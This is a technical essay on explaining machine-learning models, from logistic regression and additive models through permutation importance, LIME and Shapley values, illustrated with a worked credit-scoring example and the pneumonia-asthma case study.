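# Explaining machine learning models, from hand-chosen features to deep networks and large language models

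## What does it mean to explain a model, and what changed from one kind of model to the next?

A machine learning model is a function learned from examples. People choose its general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit those examples. Explaining a model means telling a person why it produces the outputs it does. Researchers call this work interpretability, or explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), and have disagreed for at least ten years about what either name means.

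A lender can measure how often a model predicts defaults correctly, but people still want its decisions explained. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced this demand to a mismatch between what a model optimises and what people want from it in use. A hiring algorithm should find productive staff, but it should also be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write "ethical" as a quantity to maximise. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly argued that people need explanations when the problem is not fully specified. People want reasons for a refused loan but not for how a machine sorts their post, because the machine's errors do little harm or because long use has earned it trust.

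### One loan application, three models

Lenders use credit models to predict whether an applicant will repay. According to a 2011 technical report that Lipton cites, the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as one reason. The inputs included the average age of the applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Each quantity a model receives is called an input feature, and a model whose features were chosen and named by people, as these were, is a feature-engineered model. It can be a logistic regression, a decision tree or a set of boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs add up).

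Logistic regression has one learned weight $k_i$ for each input feature $x_i$, and a learned constant $a_0$:

$$z = a_0 + k_1x_1 + \dots + k_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of repayment and $z$ is the same quantity expressed as log-odds. In an invented example, the constant is 1 and the weights are −3 for the debt ratio, −0.8 for each late payment and +0.1 for each year of average account age. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, two late payments and an average account age of six years gets $z = 1 - 1.5 - 1.6 + 0.6 = -1.5$, which is an 18% chance of repaying. With no late payments, the chance would be 52%. The late payments lower the log-odds by 1.6 compared with a spotless record, but by only 0.8 compared with an average borrower who has one late payment. A contribution's size is defined only relative to a reference input like these, called the baseline.

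If the lender uses a neural network instead, the input can be the applicant's raw records, with every transaction of the past three years in one long row of numbers, and nobody computes a debt ratio. The first layer multiplies the row by a table of learned weights, adds learned constants and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, $h_1 = \sigma(W_1x + b_1)$. The next layer does the same to $h_1$, and so on, until the last layer produces a single probability. The numbers in $h_1$ and the later layers are called activations. The weights are the same for all applicants, while the activations differ from one applicant to the next. Some combination of activations may well track something like a debt ratio, but nobody designed or labeled it.

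A gradient is a set of slopes. Each slope, $\partial f/\partial x_j$, is the rate at which the output $f$ changes when one quantity changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to determine how to adjust them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes explanation methods that instead use gradients with respect to the inputs, and many methods of this kind interpret a large slope as high sensitivity. In the logistic regression above, the slope of $z$ with respect to late payments is −0.8 for every applicant. In the network, it depends on the applicant's input values. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may greatly change a saliency map, which displays such slopes over an image.

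A language model receives the application as text, along with an instruction to write a decision. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its vector. (Nobody can increase the word "late" by one per cent, so gradients for text are slopes with respect to these vectors.) Most language models are transformers, a network design whose layers Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as additions to a running sum. At each layer $\ell$,

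$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum once attention has added its share. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so that the activations at "payments" can come to reflect the "two late" that stood before it. The MLP, a small network of the kind in the previous example, works on each position separately.

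The language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a function from text to text, which is accurate but doesn't show how many separate outputs are involved. A 200-word refusal letter takes at least 200 runs. The lender fitted the other two models to past loans and their outcomes, whereas the language model learned to predict the next token in a vast body of text and then, if it is an assistant, to follow instructions. Unless someone trained it further on the lender's files, it has not learned from this lender's defaults.

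### Kinds of explanation

The small logistic regression is an interpretable model: a person can read its decision rule, follow it, and redo the sum on paper. For the network and the language model, people usually use a post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after training. An attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in one output. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one, often only near a single applicant. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the application that would have changed the result. A language model can also produce a self-explanation, its own written account of its answer, which no earlier model could do.

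A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim used a rejected loan application as an example of the first and the features that govern how galaxies form as an example of the second. Which kind is needed depends on who is asking. The loan applicant wants a local explanation, while an auditor looking for discrimination probably needs a global one.

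An explanation is faithful if it is true of how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the refusal letter cites two late payments, but the model would have refused the same person even with a clean record, because of the postcode. The letter is then plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant has no way to tell. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, connect these terms to a dispute among language researchers over whether an explanation must be faithful to count as one. Lipton had already pointed to a similar problem in people, using the example of admissions officers who credit "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that often disguise discrimination. He feared that developers who tune explanations to please people would reproduce this habit at scale, perhaps unintentionally.

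### The dispute over the words

Lipton concluded that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and he split one common sense of it, transparency, into three tests: whether a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, and whether we understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it settles on one solution. Only the third test supports the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Nobody can step through a regression with ten thousand columns in reasonable time. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as networks, whereas a network's raw inputs are recognisable.

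Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition includes the audience and covers both interpretable models and post hoc explanations. They admitted that there was little consensus, and that evaluation in practice relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, wanted to keep interpretability and explainability separate. Under her 2019 distinction, people can interpret a model designed to be understood, but they can only explain a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey from her side of the argument, criticizes review papers as having universally missed the difference. It says that papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

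Rudin's distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable" has not held in common usage. Zhao and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms in a footnote. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, explain how the words differ but say they will use them interchangeably. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the change to the objections that interpretable models often perform worse and do not always give people the understanding they were built to provide. The distinction is still real, because a small regression can be read directly, whereas an attribution is a description of the model and can be wrong.

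Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined a third term, "mechanistic interpretability," in 2020 to distinguish his group's study of image networks from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. His later colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe counted four uses of the term. In the strict sense, it meant finding the causal mechanisms inside a network. More loosely, it meant any inspection of a network's internals. It also referred to a community that had grown up around AI safety, and to all interpretability research, partly because students and grants were going to work under that label.

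Barez and colleagues try to restore the strict sense by asking that an analysis engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. They treat input attribution only briefly because it identifies which inputs matter but leaves out the computation between input and output. The boxed definition in the same survey is looser and requires only an examination of internal computations in relation to behaviour, so the word's meaning still seems unsettled.

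### Two meanings of "feature"

The meaning of "feature" also changed, which drew less notice but confused readers more. In the logistic regression, a feature is a column, such as the debt ratio. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues still used "feature attribution" to mean scoring parts of the input, in their case words and phrases. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a geometric structure in the space of activations, typically a direction, whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour tied to that concept. An example would be a direction that is active whenever the text describes missed payments.

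An input feature is one of the quantities given to the model, while an internal feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something. Input features are known before training, but an internal feature is a hypothesis. Researchers have to find the pattern, guess what it stands for, and then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Single neurons, the individual entries in a layer's activations, are mostly poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in a language model's activations that makes the model more or less inclined to refuse requests, but that may be only one of several ways the model encodes refusal.

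### What the methods take for granted

Most explanation methods require units that mean something to a person, a way to remove or change a unit, one definite output to explain, and the ability to run the model enough times. These requirements are easy to overlook when the data is a table of named columns, because they are then met with little trouble.

A feature such as "two late payments" means something by itself. If the lender's raw records include a scanned payslip, the units are pixels, and as Mumuni and Mumuni note, an isolated pixel gives a person no useful clue to the model's decision. Its value can change without visibly changing the picture. Many tokens are words, which are easier to interpret than pixels, but some are fragments, and even a whole word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river.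 Similarly, a score for the token "late" is hard to interpret if the sentence was "never once late".

Removing a column is simple in principle, since the lender can replace its value with the average borrower's. But columns depend on each other, so the altered record may describe a borrower who does not exist, such as one with no late payments and no accounts in good standing. The problem is worse with a scan, because a black patch is itself an image of something black. Deleting a word from the application may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that removal methods tend to create such unnatural inputs, that models can stay highly confident on text cut down to nonsense, and that there was no clear criterion for choosing zeros, averages or random samples as the baseline. A change in the output may therefore mean that the word mattered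 or only that the input became strange.

The logistic regression and the network each output one probability. So did many of the language models on which researchers first tried these methods. Zhao and colleagues describe that older practice, in which researchers took a model such as BERT, typically with no more than a billion parameters (learned numbers), and trained it further with a classification layer on top. A model that writes a letter gives no such single number. One can explain the probability of the token "declined", but the model might have written "unable to approve" instead, and explaining either wording does not explain the whole letter. If the reasons come before the verdict, the input that leads to "declined" also includes text the model has just produced. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits (connected parts of a network that together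 carry out a step of its computation) still explain one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

The number of runs grows with the number of inputs. Ten columns can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all on a logistic regression in an instant. Removing each pixel once from a scan of a thousand by a thousand pixels takes a million runs. An application of 300 tokens has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, so a method that weighs combinations can sample only a tiny fraction of them, and each run may pass through billions of parameters. Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass through the network yields all the slopes at once. But they require access to the model's internals, which a company that sells its model as an online service often does not grant.

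### When a method carries over

People still run old methods on new models, and the software usually returns numbers whether or not the method still works. A method carries over from one kind of model to another if people can still compute its result, the result means what it meant before, and the method passes the same tests.

The gradient shows that an explanation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For the logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the list of weights, and it states the model's rule for every applicant. For the network, the gradient is just as easy to compute, but it describes the model's behaviour only for inputs close to one applicant's. Reading it as the model's general rule, which was correct for the regression, is now a mistake. Explanations of the network are also harder to test. Anyone can check an attribution for the regression against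 the weights, but a deep network has no comparable reference, so researchers have devised indirect checks, such as changing the network's parameters to see whether the explanation changes. Barez and colleagues report that for some attribution methods it does not.

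## How is a model built on named features explained?

People can read a logistic regression from its weights, and they usually report each weight as an odds ratio. The odds of repayment are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. The model adds up log-odds, so one more unit of feature $x_j$ multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{\text{odds at } x_j+1}{\text{odds at } x_j} = e^{k_j}$$

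The invented credit model has a weight of −0.8 for each late payment, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, so every further late payment cuts the odds by 55%, whoever the applicant is. The effect on the probability depends on where the applicant starts. A first late payment takes the earlier applicant from 52% to 33%, but takes someone at 98.2% only to 96.1%. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. The debt ratio's weight of −3 looks like the biggest in the model because one unit covers the ratio's entire range from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 0.74, a milder effect than that of one late payment.

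A decision tree's prediction can be explained by the path that led to it. Each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and the results lead the applicant to a leaf, where the prediction is the share of past borrowers who repaid. The explanation might read "20% of past borrowers with more than one late payment, a debt ratio above 0.4 and accounts younger than eight years repaid". If the path never tested the applicant's income, a different income would not have changed the prediction.

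A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that apply in order: refuse if there are more than three late payments; otherwise refuse if the debt ratio is above 0.6; otherwise approve. Someone reading the second rule has to remember that the first did not apply. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin developed with colleagues, searches for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

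With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it removes errors on more than 1% of the training examples. The search discards families of lists once it can prove that none of them beats the best list so far. If the search finishes, its result is provably optimal, but only among lists built from a set of candidate rules chosen in advance.

### One curve per feature

A single weight forces every effect into a straight line, so that the tenth late payment counts as much as the first. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

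$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

$E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes, and $g$ converts it to the scale on which the curves add up, usually log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To explain one prediction, a person finds the applicant's value on each curve, reads off the height and adds the heights to the constant $b$. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so a height above zero means that the feature raises the applicant's score relative to the training average. This baseline is part of the model, so nobody has to choose one afterwards. Some versions, called GA²Ms, also include terms for pairs of features, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, which people can view as heat maps.

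The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the modern form of the additive model, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research. Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. The algorithm fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of that tree to the first curve. It then does the same for each of the other features and repeats the whole cycle many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for that feature add up to a single step-shaped curve. In ordinary boosted trees, one tree can mix several features, so the sum can't be separated into a curve for each feature. After fitting the single-feature curves, the EBM algorithm adds terms for the pairs of features that best explain the remaining errors.

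### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for additive models began in the mid-1990s, when a large multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a rule-learning system in the same project learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send home patients with asthma, whose lower risk depended on being admitted.

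*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers knew how to remove the asthma pattern from a network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma column. They still rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy is safe. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but in a weight they could see and change.

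Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built additive models using data on 14,199 patients from that project, with 46 features per patient. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days of discharge.

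| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia results all lie within 0.015 of each other. The comparison leaves out the neural networks that had caused the trouble, but these had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M. Much of the GA²M's gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. The regression used age and other measurements grouped into bands that doctors had chosen, and the GA²M scored about 0.01 lower when it had to use the same bands.

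The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so, with everything else equal, the odds of death at 86 are about 1.9 times those of a young adult. The curve also has a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed people's health insurance or habits, but they could not rule out an artefact.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe correcting this by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They did not report testing an edited model, and testing it on the hospital records could hardly have shown that the edit was right. Asthma is also associated with lower risk among the test patients, so an edited model would probably look less accurate on them. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and deleting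 the asthma term would not change their effects.

A more recent study by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the effect of editing an EBM trained to identify past heart attacks among American survey respondents. With one threshold for everybody, the share of heart attacks the model detected was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other features carry information about sex. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced it to 1.0. But using different thresholds for men and women reduced it to 1.3 points on the EBM and 1.1 on XGBoost, an unreadable boosted-tree model. Being able to read the EBM helped the researchers see where the gap came from, but did not give them a much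 better way to reduce it.

### Tools for models too large to read

Nobody can understand a thousand boosted trees by reading them, so people study how the model's outputs change when its inputs change. LIME and SHAP, the subject of the next section, explain single predictions this way. The older tools give global explanations, which describe the model's overall behavior, and they need only the ability to run the model on altered data.

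Permutation importance measures how much a model's errors grow when one column turns into noise. The analyst shuffles column $j$ among the rows, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model again and compares the losses:

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its shuffled value, and $L$ is the loss, such as the absolute error. A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of an effect. The analyst sets column $j$ to the same value $x$ in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of $x$:

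$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{x,j})$$

Both procedures create rows that may not occur in reality. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy. If the analyst shuffles the pregnancy column, the model is evaluated on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Suppose three borrowers owe 10, 20 and 30 thousand, with monthly instalments of 100, 200 and 300. In units of 10 thousand for debt $x_1$ and 100 for instalment $x_2$, both features take the values 1, 2 and 3. The lender's loss $y$ is also 1, 2 and 3, and debt alone causes it. Many models fit these borrowers perfectly, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every borrower. The table gives the increase in total absolute error for three such models when the shuffle changes one feature's values from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 1.

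| Model | Shuffle debt | Shuffle instalment | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_1+(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The first model matches the truth. The second splits the effect between two columns, so debt gets half the importance it should. In the third, an irrelevant column scores higher than debt does in the true model. All the scores are calculated correctly, since the third model would respond to a borrower with a debt of 3 and an instalment of 1, even though the lender has no such borrower.

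Partial dependence also fails on the third model. The debt curve is flat and then steep (heights 2.67, 2.67 and 4.67), although the true relationship is a straight line. The instalment curve is U-shaped (3.67, 2.67 and 3.67) when it should be flat.

Hooker and Mentch found the same inflation in a simulation. They generated outcomes from ten features with known coefficients and trained random forests and small neural networks. When the features were independent, the importance rankings were correct. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked those two above others with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolates beyond the data with the same linear formula, so the problem requires both correlated features and a flexible model. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical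 test to detect when such extrapolation has distorted a score.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of the impossible rows by making only small moves. The analyst cuts the range of feature $j$ into intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and uses only the rows that fall within each interval. For each of these rows, the analyst moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge and records how much the prediction changes. Averaging the changes within each interval and adding the averages from left to right gives the curve:

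$$ALE_j(x) = \sum_{k \le k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \left[ f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j}) \right] - c$$

$I_k$ is the set of $n_k$ rows in interval $k$, $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the row's other features, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and $c$ centres the curve on zero. With edges at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the curves for the third toy model are now correct, as the debt curve rises by 1 per interval and the instalment curve stays flat. With edges at 1, 2 and 3, the debt curve rises by 1 and then stops. The curves therefore depend on the choice of intervals, especially where rows are scarce.

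Permutation importance can also be adapted to correlated features. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) shuffles them in pairs. In the toy example this gives 4 for all three models, but it doesn't show which of the two columns is responsible. Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other things, retraining the model without the column, or shuffling the column only among rows where the other features are similar. In the toy example both methods give zero for the instalment and zero for debt, because either column can stand in for the other. These methods measure what a column adds to the other columns, not how much the model relies on it.

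### The price in accuracy

These tools would matter less if additive models were as accurate as any other kind, as Caruana and colleagues could claim in 2015. The most useful current comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard built on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest set at 1,000. A model that leads another by 400 points is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets.

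Boosted trees now have competition from tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. Such a network receives the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), who have a competing model of this kind, reproduce the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax*. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the measure in the last column below as how much lower the best method's error is than the listed method's, averaged over the datasets.

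| Method | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

The boosted trees, the EBM and the linear models are the tuned and ensembled versions, which combine several models of the same kind. Judging by the ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, though the error column indicates that the margin is probably usually small. Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM about 98% of the time, and by much more. Additive models have stayed fairly close to boosted trees in performance, while the best foundation models now perform much better than both.

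On some datasets the choice of model hardly matters, which can be hard to see from averages across datasets. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 survey respondents, and after removing two columns that were consequences of heart disease, they found that every AUC fell between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The best foundation model reached 0.8440 and the EBM 0.8430, but the foundation model took about 1,150 seconds to make predictions for a test set that the EBM handled in 0.1 seconds. Even plain logistic regression reached 0.8405, so this data had little complicated structure for any model to find. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better with more rows and columns.

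TabArena also leaves out data that change between training and use. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with pair terms that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a 300-dataset benchmark. They then removed connected regions from 40 regression datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the removed regions, where their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This is some reason to prefer smooth curves when new cases may differ from old ones, although they tested only one kind of change and compared their model only with LightGBM.

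### Where readability ends

The readmission model in Caruana and colleagues' study had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. The researchers prefer to show every term when a model has fewer than a hundred, but for this one they showed three patients, with the six terms that raised each one's risk most. These local explanations are exact but partial, and nobody is going to look through 4,000 graphs to find another rule like the one about asthma. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) similarly argue that people take in a picture at a glance but have to read a row of data with 500 columns one value at a time, and that working memory holds only about seven values.

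Interactions reduce readability even faster. The pneumonia data have 1,035 possible pairs of features, and the GA²M used ten of them. Dimitriadis and colleagues' model includes every pair, so a table with 50 columns needs 1,225 surfaces as well as 50 curves. Its good ranking is therefore little evidence of how well a model that a person could read through would perform. A pair term can also reverse the trend in a single feature's curve. In the pneumonia model, the age-and-cancer term is highest for the youngest cancer patients and falls with age, while the main age curve rises. Interactions among three or more features do not fit on a heat map, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such interactions dominate.

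Everything so far assumes that people understand the columns. If a lender buys a risk score from another company, the model's curve for that score may be clear even if the lender doesn't know what went into the score. Ordinary column names can also mislead. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that it was not measured or was assumed to be normal. The model has a curve between 40 and 120, although no patient has a recorded rate in that range.

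Even a short model with well-understood columns only describes associations. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model can change the curves of the remaining features. A treatment's actual effect does not depend on which columns an analyst included. One of their patients had a high predicted risk of readmission partly because of large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The doses probably indicate a persistent infection, and withholding the drug would be unlikely to prevent readmission. Similarly, an odds ratio of 0.45 compares borrowers who differ by one late payment and match in the other columns. A borrower cannot use it to predict how avoiding her next late payment would affect her ability to repay.

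## How do LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction, and what do their guarantees cover?

LIME and SHAP produce attributions by running the model on altered copies of the input, so they work on boosted trees, neural networks and any other model that returns a number. Karolczak and Stefanowski observe that explanations of tabular-data models still rely heavily on such methods.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple linear surrogate to a model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input as a list of components that can be on or off, such as the words of a text. The method then has four steps:

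1. Switch off random components to make several thousand altered inputs.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Weight each altered input by its nearness to the original.
4. Select at most $K$ components, and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs using only those.

In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is the surrogate $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

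Here $f$ is the model, $z'$ is the on-off description of the altered input $z$, and $D$ is a distance. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly an altered input's weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, in this case by ruling out any surrogate with more than $K$ nonzero weights. The surrogate's weights are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. They also tested LIME on small logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words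 on average. This is good evidence that LIME picks the right features, but they did not check the sizes of its scores.

The sizes depend on $\sigma$. Suppose a credit model predicts a default risk of 10% for a baseline borrower, 20% for someone with low income alone, 15% with high debt alone and 40% with both. To explain the prediction for an applicant with both, LIME can use all four combinations because there are only two features. The table shows the result when $D^2$ is the number of features switched off.

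| Width $\sigma$ | Income score | Debt score | Surrogate's risk at baseline (model: 10%) | Surrogate's risk for applicant (model: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.7 | 19.7 | −4.5% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 2.0% | 38.9% |
| Very large | 17.5 | 12.5 | 6.3% | 36.3% |

With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives each feature a score close to the effect of removing only that feature from the applicant's actual record, which is 25 points for income and 20 for debt. These effects add up to 45 points, although the applicant's predicted risk is only 30 points above the baseline. A wider neighbourhood gives more weight to the baseline borrower and lowers both scores.

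When LIME varies a numerical column, the kernel width $\sigma$ can change a score's sign. Suppose predicted risk falls from 50% with one credit card to 30% with two and 10% with three, then rises by 2 points with each further card. For an applicant with four cards and altered copies with one to seven, $\sigma = 1$ gives a slope of +1.1 points per card and $\sigma = 3$ gives −3.7. Each line is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, and LIME doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines another source of uncertainty, random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered inputs and reporting it to the user.

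### The Shapley value

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) replaces LIME's free choice of weights with a rule from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who cooperate should divide what they earn. If $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group $S$ can get without the others, player $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

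$N$ is the set of all players, and the term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average contribution when the players join in a random order.

In the loan example, income and debt can be added in two orders. Adding income first raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and adding debt then raises it to 40%, so income adds 10 points and debt adds 20. If debt is added first, it adds 5 points and income adds 25. The averages are 17.5 points for income and 12.5 for debt, which sum to the 30-point rise.

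Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, listed in *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026). The shares must add up to the full group's payoff minus the empty group's (completeness). Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (dummy). If one game's payoffs are the sum of two other games' payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two games (additivity, or linearity).

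Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called it mathematically convenient and less innocent than the other axioms. Without it, one could divide the total equally among all players who contribute anything, which would give income and debt 15 points each. That rule would ignore the sizes of the weights in a linear model, so additivity is useful there, but Kumar and colleagues see much less reason for it when features interact.

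In the loan example, low income alone adds 10 points to the predicted risk and high debt alone adds 5. The combination adds another 15, which the Shapley value splits equally, so income scores 17.5 and debt 12.5. A second model might predict 10% at the baseline, 27.5% for low income alone, 22.5% for high debt alone and 40% for both. Its features don't interact, but their scores are the same. The difference would matter to the applicant, because clearing the debt would lower the predicted risk by 20 points under the first model and by 12.5 under the second.

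The effects of an interaction can also cancel out completely in Shapley values. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) describes a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. Switching either feature always changes the output, but when both are on, each gets a Shapley value of zero. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets the same score, even if one value is a hundred times larger than another.

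### From a prediction to a game

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned a prediction into a game whose players are the input features. The payoff of a set of features is the output one would expect from the model if only those features' values were known:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

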